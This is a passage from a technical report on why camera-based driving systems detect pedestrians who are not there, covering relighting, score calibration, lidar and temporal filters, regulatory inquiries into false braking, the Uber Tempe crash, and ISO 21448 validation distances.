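The two existing image generators made both detectors worse. InstructPix2Pix did not reliably preserve the pedestrians, and a label left on an empty patch of darkness trains a detector to report people who are not there. It also shrank the images to about 30% of their original width, which may explain part of the decline in performance.

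Because these percentages measure missed people at fixed levels of FPPI, the fall from 20% to 16% could mean that real people scored higher, ghosts scored lower, or both. A car with a fixed threshold could even report more ghosts after retraining. George and colleagues tested the retrained detectors only at night, so they did not measure whether night training made the detectors worse by day.

### Relighting the image first

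Software can also relight dark images to suit the detector, rather than adapting the detector to the dark. Xu and colleagues did this with the diffusion model that caused extra errors at sunset, and it was more useful in real darkness. On ExDark, a collection of 7,363 low-light photographs, a detector trained and tested on relit images reached a mean average precision of 87.1% over twelve categories, compared with 76.6% for the best rival method. The gain for people was smaller, from 81.3% to 85.1%.

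Making the light even and neutral should in principle also remove the shadows that cause false detections. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that the model can invent features or remove faint ones. At night, a faint feature on a pavement could be a person.

One proposal for limiting the risk is to relight images only when the detector is doing badly. Relighting starts when the highest score in the image falls below 0.3 and stops when it rises above 0.5. In recorded simulator drives at sunset, this rule would have relit only 0.4% of the images. However, a shadow that scores 0.8 as a pedestrian would keep relighting switched off, as would a well-lit car next to a person in the dark.

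The driving tests used traffic cones in a simulator. At night, the car hit 33% of the cones without relighting and 25% with it, compared with 22% in daylight. The results for sunset are inconsistent. With continuous relighting, the car had about 19 collisions per lap in one comparison and 30 in another, and the higher figure is no better than the result without relighting.

### Adjusting the scores to the light

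A cheaper option leaves the image alone and reinterprets the scores. Ma and Aelterman did this for lens flare. They grouped a detector's boxes by the strength of the flare and counted how often each score occurred among correct and false boxes. Each score $a$ at flare strength $m$ then has a log-likelihood ratio:

$$\text{LLR}(a, m) = \log_{10}\frac{P(a \mid \text{correct}, m)}{P(a \mid \text{false}, m)}$$

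Suppose that without flare, a score of 0.6 is three times as common among correct boxes as among false ones. The base-10 logarithm of that ratio is 0.48. If severe flare makes the same score twice as common among false boxes as among correct ones, the logarithm falls to −0.30. A filter that requires a positive value would keep a box with this score when there is no flare and drop it in severe flare. It would therefore also miss a real person whose box scored 0.6 in the flare.

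The gain in average precision was small. Ma and Aelterman measured the strength of the flare by comparing each image with a copy that had none. A car on the road has no such copy, so it would need another way to estimate the flare.

Kyutoku, Kawanishi and colleagues (2017), in *A Preliminary Study on Reliability Estimation of Pedestrian Detectors*, tried to estimate a detector's reliability from the brightness of the image. They defined reliability by two thresholds, the one at which the detector first misses a real person as the threshold rises from a low value, and the one at which it first reports a false detection as the threshold falls from a high value.

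These two values show whether any threshold can keep every real person and exclude every false detection. If the first real person disappears at 62 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the first false detection appears at 48, any threshold between them works. If a change of light shifts the values to 45 and 58, every threshold will miss a real person, let in a false detection, or both. Kyutoku and colleagues found that both values changed when they altered the brightness or contrast of the same image.

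They then trained a program to predict the first of the two values from seven measurements, including average brightness, contrast and the share of saturated pixels. Its average error was 13.7 points, which they considered too large. They left false detections for later work because changing the exposure had mainly changed how many people the detector missed. The detector was an older type, and all the original footage came from daytime streets.

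Even a rough estimate of the detector's reliability in the current light could be useful, because the car can use it without discarding any detections. For example, the car can slow down when the light makes a "no pedestrian" result unreliable. A related kind of monitor, used in the research braking system SMIRK, rejects input that differs too much from the training images.

### Waiting for several images

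The simplest filter over time requires the detector to report a pedestrian in several successive images before the car reacts. Suppose a detector produces 0.001 spurious detections per image, a hundredth of the 0.1 FPPI sometimes treated as a working point. At 10 images a second, that is still

$$0.001 \times 10 \times 3600 = 36$$

false pedestrians an hour. If errors in successive images were independent, the chance of five in a row would be $0.001^5$, or $10^{-15}$. With 36,000 images an hour, this would happen about once in three million years.

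But a steady shadow can cause the same error in image after image. Let $q$ be the chance that a false detection recurs in the next image. The 36 detections an hour then form $36(1-q)$ separate episodes, and the number that last for at least $k$ images is

$$36\,(1-q)\,q^{\,k-1}$$

| Chance of recurring in the next image | Average length of an episode | Episodes per hour of at least 5 images | Episodes per hour of at least 10 images |
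|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent errors) | 0.1 seconds | Practically none | Practically none |
| 0.5 | 0.2 seconds | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1 second | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Waiting longer removes nearly all the flickering detections but hardly any of the steady ones. When $q$ is 0.9, the five-image rule still lets through a false pedestrian every 25 minutes.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a false object that lasted for 24 successive frames of a recorded drive, or about twelve seconds. The braking it required in each frame was moderate, but over the whole episode it added up to a speed loss of 17.5 metres per second. The paper does not attribute this object to light.

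Requiring five detections in a row before the car reacts also delays its reaction to real people. At 10 images a second, five detections take at least 0.4 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time. The delay is longer if the detector misses the person in some images, because each miss restarts the count.

| Chance of detecting the person in each image | Average wait for five detections in a row | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
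|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 seconds | 6 metres |
| 95% | 0.5 seconds | 7 metres |
| 80% | 0.9 seconds | 13 metres |
| 60% | 2.9 seconds | 40 metres |

These figures assume that misses are independent, which is no more realistic than it is for false detections. A person in deep shade may go undetected in every image. The rule therefore causes the most misses in poor light, among the people who are already hardest to detect.

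Experiments confirm that interruptions in detection are dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) studied what happened when a car stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new. The car began braking 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision.

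Kozlov and Osokin shorten such gaps by keeping a box that scores as low as 0.2 if it overlaps a detection in the previous image. The check takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. But it also prolongs false detections, because a shadow that exceeds the normal threshold once can stay in the output for as long as it scores above 0.2.

A cautious emergency-braking monitor can miss many collisions that braking could prevent. The one in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) waits for consecutive scans, among other conditions, before it brakes. In trials with objects crossing the car's path, it braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases (1.1%) and failed to brake in 8,387 of 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided (24%). The paper defends this balance because the monitor is a last resort behind the car's main driving system,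 but it would be hard to justify if the monitor were the only safeguard. Uber had also built a delay before emergency braking into the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Checking against lidar or radar

Comparing camera detections with lidar data helps testers find steady shadows. A car can make the same comparison while driving, using lidar or radar. The effect on safety depends on how the software combines the second sensor's data with the camera's.

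Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians, independently. If the car reacts only when both detect a person, it misses 9.75% of people, almost twice as many as with one sensor. If it reacts when either sensor detects a person, it misses only 0.25%, but it reacts to the false detections of both.

Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, designed a monitor simple enough to run on a small, certifiable processor. It divides the ground around the car into square cells and uses lidar points to estimate the probability $P$ that each cell is occupied. For every reported object $o$, it takes the highest probability within the area $A_o$ that the object should cover, plus a safety margin:

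$$\eta(o) = \max_{\zeta \in A_o} P(\zeta)$$

where $\zeta$ is a position on the ground. If $\eta$ is below 0.8, the monitor classes the object as false. A shadow reported as a pedestrian on an empty road might have a highest value of 0.1 and would fail. The monitor also works in reverse. An occupied cell that no reported object covers indicates a missed obstacle.

The formula uses the highest value in the area, so one solid object there is enough to confirm the report. A pole mistaken for a pedestrian therefore always passes, and a shadow next to a litter bin could pass because of the bin. A camera's estimate of distance is often uncertain, which enlarges the area and makes the second kind of error more likely.

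Real people can fail the check if the lidar cannot reach them. Buerkle and colleagues moved objects to false positions in this study rather than testing ghosts directly, but each move creates a ghost in one place and a missed object in another. With cells half a metre wide, the monitor reliably detected shifts of 0.7 metres or more. At a simulated junction and on real lidar recordings, it found only about 90% of even the larger errors, because other objects hid some of them from the lidar. If the monitor were used to filter out ghosts, it could also remove a pedestrian whom the camera detects but who is hidden from the lidar.

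The monitor also checks whether each object's movement is physically possible. This caught more than 95% of sudden jumps of over 0.4 metres when such errors were rare. It caught none of the permanent shifts, because the object's movement remained consistent, and it would fail to flag a steady shadow for the same reason.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, use lidar only to guard against missed obstacles. Their safety layer finds solid objects, without having to identify them, by a geometric method whose limits they can calculate. The layer brakes if the car might hit an object that the neural network has not reported. In 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, 7,565 obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of them as missed by the geometric method, but on inspection all were labelling errors or objects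 that the method had split in two.

The layer never removes a detection that the network makes and the lidar does not, so false detections remain. It also adds some, though in a simulated test these had little effect on the car's speed. The layer helps suppress false detections only indirectly. Because it guards against missed obstacles, an engineer can filter the camera's detections more strictly. With stricter filtering, however, the car may brake late and hard for a person it would otherwise have slowed down for.

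| Error | Movement check | Lidar occupancy check | Perception Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost that jumps about | Often caught | Caught on open road | Not caught |
| Steady shadow on open road | Not caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Pole reported as a pedestrian | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Real person missed by the camera | Not caught | Caught if the lidar can reach them | Car brakes if a collision is possible |

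Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that lidar's range shrinks to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. A sensor that reaches 100 metres in clear weather would reach one metre in dense fog, so a filter that required lidar confirmation would remove almost every pedestrian from the output. The software therefore has to recognise when the lidar has lost its range, and stop treating a lack of lidar points as evidence that nobody is there.

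### Why a second camera is a weaker check

Two cameras on the same car record the same shadow at the same moment, so detectors with similar training will probably classify it the same way. A low sun can also dazzle both cameras at once.

Comparing an object's position in the two images is more informative than comparing the two detectors' outputs. A nearby object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference gives its distance. A shadow lies flat on the road, so its "head" is farther away than its "feet", unlike a standing person's. The same method can identify a lens ghost. If the cameras are identical and parallel, the sun and its lens ghost each appear at the same position in both images, so the calculation would place the ghost infinitely far away, not 15 metres ahead.

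This works best at short range. Bansal and colleagues note that the error of a stereo camera's distance estimate grows with the square of the distance, whereas a lidar's grows only in proportion to it. Matching the stereo camera's two images also requires visible detail, which darkness and overexposure remove. A single moving camera can compare successive images instead, as part of Nassi and colleagues' check against projected figures does, but this depends on light in the same way.

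### Who bears the cost

If the probability that a person is there is $p$, braking is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

where $C_b$ is the cost of braking for no one and $C_m$ the cost of failing to brake for a real person. If failing to brake is 20 times as bad, the car should brake when $p$ exceeds about 5%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, 0.1% is enough. To apply the formula, an engineer first has to convert the confidence score into a probability, for example with a method like Ma and Aelterman's.

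The formula also shows that a car need not require equally strong evidence for every reaction. Slowing gently when no one is there does much less harm than an emergency stop, so weaker evidence can justify it. A car could slow gently when it first detects a possible pedestrian and brake hard only after further images or a second sensor had confirmed the detection.

Missed detections mostly harm pedestrians, who did not buy the car or choose its settings. In poor light, these are people on dark streets or in front of a low sun. The people in the car and the drivers behind it are the ones affected by a false detection. Buerkle and colleagues class false detections as a matter of comfort, not safety, though a sudden stop can also lead to a rear-end collision.

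Owners complain about false braking, but usually nobody notices when the system misses a pedestrian who comes to no harm. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to filter detections strictly. However, lenient filtering can also harm pedestrians, because a driver tired of false alarms may switch off the automatic braking.

More sensors can reduce both false detections and missed people, but manufacturers disagree about whether they are worth the cost. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras, while Waymo's driverless cars combine cameras with lidar and radar. Supporters of the camera-only approach argue that people drive by sight and that cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car. A safety system in millions of cars may save more pedestrians than a better one in a few thousand. Extra sensors also produce false detections of their own, such as those caused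 by radar echoes from metal bridges. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* notes that extra sensors raise development costs and require more processing to align their data. Even Bansal and colleagues, who rely on lidar, attribute some past crashes partly to unforeseen interactions in software that combines sensors.

Supporters of using several sensors argue that a camera-only car has no check that is independent of the lighting. Its detector, distance estimates and run-time monitors all use the same images, so a low sun can cause errors in all three at once. More training may make such failures rarer, but it is hard to prove that no unfamiliar shadow will cause one.

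Lidar helps more with some false detections than with others. It helps a lot when light or shadow on an open road looks like a person, because it measures directly whether a solid object is there, while a camera-only system has to infer this. It adds little when a pole looks like a person, since both sensors correctly detect a solid object and only the image can show what it is.

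## What happens on the road when a vehicle brakes for no one?

A false pedestrian detection that gets past the filters may still have no effect on the car. After detection, other software estimates how the supposed person is moving, predicts where they will go, and determines whether the car must react. The car may then carry on, slow a little, or stop suddenly with a truck behind it.

### From a false box to the brakes

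The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involving a test car operated by Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the car's software responded to objects. The software tracked each detected object, calculated its speed and direction, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted several possible paths from the object's past positions and the usual goal of objects in that class. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's planned speed or steering.

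Each step can add to the detector's error. Suppose the box around a shadow jumps 15 centimetres toward the lane between two images taken 0.1 seconds apart. A tracker that treats the jump as real movement will calculate a speed of 1.5 metres per second, a normal walking pace. The car may then predict that the shadow will be in front of it two seconds later. Averaging over several images reduces this error but adds delay.

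Whether a car brakes for a false detection also depends on how its software classifies the object. Uber's software treated an "other" object as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path, but it could predict that a pedestrian beside the road would cross. A shadow next to the lane might therefore have made the car brake if it was classified as a pedestrian, but not if it was classified as "other".

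### Near, lasting and in the lane

To stop before an object at distance $d$, a car travelling at speed $v$ needs a steady deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

The table shows the result in metres per second squared.

| Distance to the false pedestrian | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 30 metres | 3.2 | 12.9 |
| 15 metres | 6.4 | 25.7 |

Police in Tempe estimated that Uber's car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on the dry road there. The car could not reach the two largest values in the table, so in those cases it would drive through the false pedestrian even with its brakes fully on. The software has time to slow the car gently if a shadow triggers the detector from far away, but not if the shadow first triggers it at 15 metres.

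The distance at which software can safely ignore a detection depends on the car's speed. In *Driving Through Ghosts*, Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) reduced the area that a simulated car could use for its decisions. At an average speed of only about 15 km/h, the car completed 97.5% of its town drives using only information from within 18 metres, as many as with the full view. With a 12-metre limit, it completed 57.5%. In such slow traffic, software could apparently ignore a false pedestrian 40 metres ahead without any loss, but on a motorway it could not safely ignore a real one at that distance.

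The duration of braking matters because the speed a car loses is its deceleration multiplied by the braking time. Braking at 6 metres per second squared for 0.2 seconds slows the car by 4 km/h, which its passengers would feel as a jolt. Braking at the same rate for two seconds slows it by 43 km/h.

The main danger then comes from behind. If the following driver brakes in exactly the same way after a delay $r$, the gap between the two vehicles shrinks by at most

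$$\Delta g = r\,\Delta v$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed that the first car loses. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a loss of 43 km/h shortens the gap by 18 metres. On an empty road the same braking would do little harm, but a motorcyclist 10 metres behind would have to react faster, brake harder or swerve.

### Complaints about Teslas in sun and shadow

In these records, the official inquiry with the most reports of false braking by cars with driver assistance covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened it in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates. Drivers typically described slowing by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed,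 with no vehicle ahead in their lane.

Those figures imply a wide range of decelerations. Since 10 miles per hour is 4.47 metres per second,

$$a_{\min} = \frac{4.47}{3} \approx 1.5 \text{ m/s}^2, \qquad a_{\max} = \frac{8.94}{1} \approx 8.9 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The lower value is mild braking, and the higher is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. But NHTSA gives the speed losses and the times as separate ranges, so perhaps no car lost 20 miles per hour in a single second. A loss of 15 miles per hour in two seconds, in the middle of both ranges, is a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared. Drivers' memories of a frightening moment are also an imprecise measure of both speed and time.

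NHTSA identified no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA also judged that following vehicles had not come close enough to cause a crash. The gap formula makes this plausible. At 70 miles per hour, a driver two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres. If the Tesla ahead loses 20 miles per hour and the following driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, about 49 metres remain. A driver half a second behind would have about two metres left.

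Many of the complaints described sunny weather and shadows on the road, which suggests but does not establish that shadows caused the braking. Sunshine casts shadows on most roads, and drivers may use cruise control mainly on long daytime journeys. If 70% of the distance driven with the system on was in sunshine, about 70% of the complaints would come from sunny drives even if the light had no effect. The closing document does not compare the share of complaints from sunny drives with the share of distance driven in sunshine.

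NHTSA does not identify what the software had detected when the cars braked, so the detector might have mistaken a shadow for a vehicle or some other obstacle rather than a pedestrian. The inquiry covered Tesla's adaptive cruise control and the more advanced functions, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which can slow the car without the warnings that accompany emergency braking. It did not cover automatic emergency braking.

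Some of Tesla's own data fitted the timing of its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. If radar had been helping the software reject false camera detections, removing it would have led to more false braking. But the switch also required new software, and the closing document does not separate the effects of the two changes.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the cars braked. It rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, and NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with recall 21V846, the opening of the inquiry and press coverage. Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the problem. NHTSA later counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but owners may also have got used to the braking and stopped complaining.

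NHTSA closed the inquiry because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", without requiring Tesla to act. It added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a safety defect. In a separate inquiry into the opposite failure, NHTSA examined whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving detects poor visibility and responds to it properly. It counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, before moving that inquiry to a more advanced stage.

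### Trucks that brake for steel and bridges

False braking by trucks has a worse record. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) describes an inquiry into an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks that Daimler Truck North America built between 2017 and 2022. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in 2023 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the next stage, in October 2025. By then it had reviewed 347 possibly related reports. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death.

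About 7% of the truck reports involved a crash, while none of the Tesla reports did. The trucks' emergency braking can be more severe than the slowing that Tesla owners described. Adler reported in *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking* that complaints ranged from a brief touch of the brakes to a complete stop in the travel lane. The 7% figure doesn't measure the chance that a false activation ends in a crash, because drivers and trucking companies may not report a harmless jolt. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the trucks by about 5 miles per hour.

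NHTSA compared four braking systems in these trucks. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance had similar failure rates, while a fourth system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models from the same years. Differences in how companies used the trucks might explain some of that gap, but the gap still suggests that the design of the braking system affects the number of false activations.

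Two known triggers of unnecessary braking have nothing to do with pedestrians. In a test at NHTSA's research centre, a Freightliner braked hard for a steel plate of the kind that covers a trench in the road. Daimler objected that the test did not represent real driving, but the company later found a trigger on a real road. Daimler Truck North America's *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (2025) warned owners that a feature of one overpass near Louisville could set off emergency braking.

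Only the southbound side of the overpass had the feature. Daimler advised drivers to avoid it or else use the right-hand lane, where braking seemed least likely, and told those in the other lanes to be ready to override the brakes. The company had asked the state to fix the road, and its engineers believed other manufacturers' systems would probably react the same way. Engineers can return to a fixed trigger like this one, which makes it easier to investigate than a shadow that may be in the same place for only a few minutes a day.

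NHTSA has not attributed the trucks' braking to false pedestrian detections either. In its April letter to Daimler, *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), it raised many other possibilities. It asked how the system identifies false targets, whether other vehicles' radars interfere with it, and how far out of alignment a sensor can be before the system detects the problem. It also asked how long the brakes stay on and whether a driver has to release the accelerator before pressing it again to override them.

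The inquiry was still open in May 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA25006-01* (2026) gave Daimler until 13 July to answer the questions about the system's design and the causes of the braking.

### Driverless cars and the traffic behind them

When a driverless car brakes for no reason, nobody is there to press the accelerator. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, recalled the software in its 1,194 vehicles in August 2024 after an NHTSA inquiry into hard braking. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) lists 7,632 hard-braking events and ten crashes to which the cars contributed. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists.

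NHTSA counted every event above certain thresholds, such as a set rate of deceleration, without judging whether the braking was appropriate, so these numbers are not a crash rate for false braking. Some of the cars may have been braking for real people. Cruise disputed that a recall was necessary but agreed to one to end the inquiry (Insurance Journal, 2024). The company had also given NHTSA data that, it said, showed far less unexpected braking by its cars than by human drivers.

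Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) gives three causes for the braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could become less precise when a follower was very near, or the software could react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. A false pedestrian detection would fit only the third cause, and Cruise does not mention one.

The first three crashes in the inquiry happened with a safety driver at the wheel. A trained driver therefore cannot always prevent a rear-end collision, perhaps because the car can lose much of its speed before the driver realises that nothing is there.

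The robotaxi company Zoox recalled the software of 258 vehicles in March 2025. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports four crashes, three of them with injuries. In April 2024, according to Zoox, a test car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a bicyclist beside it just as a motorcyclist accelerated to overtake. The motorcycle hit the car from behind. Four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes in San Francisco hit another Zoox car.

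In the Las Vegas crash, the software correctly detected a real bicyclist but responded wrongly, so a better detector would not have prevented the crash. Claims Journal (2025) reported Zoox's explanation that the software could be overcautious when the vehicle's traffic light had just turned green and a bicyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. It could also brake hard when a motorcyclist or bicyclist approached rapidly (from behind, according to NHTSA). A count of false braking therefore cannot serve as a count of false detections, even when a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

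### The second of delay in Tempe

Fear of false braking can also harm people when the obstacle is real. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions and had to predict her path as if it had just detected a new object. The table shows the main stages, based on the NTSB's published data.

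| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
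| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator; gradual slowing |

Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay, which they called action suppression. It began when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

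If the car could still avoid the collision after the delay, it would brake up to those limits. Otherwise, it would only alert the operator and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The NTSB found that this last rule increased the risk of testing on public roads.

The operator had no warning during the one-second delay. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the alert and the suppression as simultaneous, but the NTSB's data show that the alert came at the end of the delay, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down toward a phone.

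The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If the software had started braking immediately but kept its limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour, rather than the actual 39. If it had braked at the full 7 metres per second squared immediately, which no real brakes can do, the impact speed would have been about 18 miles per hour.

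The software recognised the danger late, which lost more time than the one-second delay that followed. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was 74 metres from the pedestrian, and a steady deceleration of 2.7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. If the software had kept the record of her movement across the road, it might have predicted the collision early enough for such moderate braking.

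Uber had reason to fear needless emergency stops, which can cause rear-end crashes like those that later involved Cruise and Zoox. In delaying braking, Uber also assumed that an attentive operator would deal with real emergencies. The NTSB concluded that such an operator would probably have had time to avoid the Uber crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

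Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving, without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber made those systems available during automated driving, kept an object's movement history when its classification changed, and allowed the software to brake up to its limit even when braking could no longer prevent a collision.

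Herzberg's death is not evidence of how darkness affects cameras. The road had street lighting, and the detections in the NTSB's timeline came from radar and lidar, which work without it.

### Learning to drive among ghosts

False detections can also affect how a car learns to react. In behavioural cloning, a neural network learns to drive by imitating recorded drives. Bühler and colleagues considered recordings in which the car's software had reported some obstacles that did not exist. The expert driver knew the true situation and drove straight through them. In the training data, the same report of an obstacle was therefore sometimes followed by braking and sometimes not.

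Suppose a hundred recorded moments look identical to the network, each appearing to show a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. In 60 of them, the pedestrian was false and the expert drove on. In the other 40, the pedestrian was real and the expert stopped. Bühler and colleagues trained their network to minimise the absolute difference between its planned positions and the expert's. When the inputs are identical, the median of the expert's positions minimises that difference. Here the median is to drive on, so the network would learn to do so in all hundred cases, including those with a real pedestrian. If 60 of the pedestrians were real and 40 false, it would learn to stop every time.

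The network needs information that distinguishes the two cases. Bühler and colleagues provided each object's confidence score by drawing the object on an overhead map, called Soft BEV (for "bird's-eye view"), with a strength proportional to the score. They compared this map with an ordinary one in the CARLA simulator, in a town with moderate traffic and false obstacles added near the car.

| Car's input | Average speed | Average jerk | Drives with a collision |
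|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map, no false obstacles | 4.2 | 20.5 | 0% |
| Ordinary map, false obstacles, scores ignored | 3.2 | 24.1 | 0% |
| Ordinary map, low-scoring obstacles removed | 4.0 | 20.6 | 5% |
| Soft BEV, false obstacles | 4.2 | 20.4 | 5% |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a higher value means a rougher ride. The car that ignored the scores drove less smoothly and 24% more slowly because it reacted to obstacles that were not there. With Soft BEV, speed and smoothness returned to normal. Removing objects with low scores worked almost as well, though the car slowed slightly more when the false obstacles' scores differed from what the engineers had assumed.

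Both methods that recovered the speed had some collisions, while the car that braked for everything had none. This would be consistent with the trade-off between false and missed detections, but Bühler and colleagues caution that the collision figures have little statistical significance.

The false obstacles in these tests were also easier to recognise as false than a steady shadow would be, because they typically lasted two or three images and had lower scores than real objects. The simulation added them directly to the map, without camera images or changes of light. A shadow that scores 0.9 as a pedestrian for two seconds would give such a network much the same input as a real person, and the network would have learned to brake for it. Bühler and colleagues assume that engineers would find and correct consistent errors of this kind in separate validation tests.

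## How rare must false braking be, and how can that be shown?

No camera-based system will be free of false braking, so a manufacturer has to decide how much is tolerable and show that its cars stay within that limit. The main guide is ISO 21448, the international standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A typical example is a working camera and detector that report a shadow as a pedestrian. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of a car's electronics, such as a broken sensor.

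### The SOTIF process

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the steps of the standard. Engineers specify the system and list behaviours that could be hazardous. They drop a behaviour from the list if people can generally control its consequences or if it harms nobody. For the rest, they set an acceptance criterion, the highest rate of harm they will tolerate.

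They then search for weaknesses in the system and for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into hazardous behaviour. A triggering condition could be a low sun that casts a pole's shadow across the lane. If the risk looks too high, they change the system or restrict its use and start again. Otherwise they plan and carry out tests, decide whether to release the system, and continue to monitor it on the road.

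Tests must cover unforeseen dangers as well as listed ones. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Railings whose evening shadow has caused a false detection are a known hazardous scenario, which engineers can test directly. The scenario is unknown if a bridge's shadow would cause the same error but no test car has passed at the hour when it falls on the road. To find such cases, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and running long-term tests with a fleet of cars.

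In the standard's worked example of automatic emergency braking (AEB), unintended braking can cause a rear-end collision or make someone inside the vehicle fall. The standard treats false braking as a matter of safety because following drivers cannot always avoid the collision, and it can cause harm. Buerkle and colleagues had treated false detections as a matter of comfort.

### From crash statistics to a test distance

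An acceptance criterion needs a benchmark for the risk. In the AEB example, the benchmark is the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions, and false braking must not be more frequent than that. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance. Emergency braking exists to prevent rear-end collisions, so it should not cause more of them than it could prevent.

If drivers in a country have $N$ rear-end collisions a year over a total of $M$ kilometres, the criterion is

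$$A = \frac{N}{M}$$

If there were 600,000 collisions in 600 billion kilometres (invented round numbers), the limit would be one false braking per million kilometres. Engineers can tighten the limit with a safety factor.

The benchmark is stricter than necessary in one respect, because it counts every false braking as a collision. But it is also too lenient, because it allows a system to cause as many rear-end collisions as human drivers do. Emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision, so such a system would make the roads more dangerous than before.

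The next step is to work out how far test cars must drive. Suppose a system brakes falsely at an average rate of $R$ per kilometre and the events are independent of each other. Their number over a distance $d$ then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none is $e^{-Rd}$. The test should pass a system that is no better than the limit with a probability of at most $\alpha$. Setting $e^{-A\tau} = \alpha$ gives the required distance without a single false braking:

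$$\tau = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

For a limit of one per million kilometres and an $\alpha$ of 0.05 (a confidence of 95%), the distance is 3.0 million kilometres. A hundred test cars each driving 500 kilometres a day would need 60 days. The example in the standard uses a confidence of only 67%, which would reduce the distance to 1.1 million kilometres. A confidence of 99% would raise it to 4.6 million. ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level.

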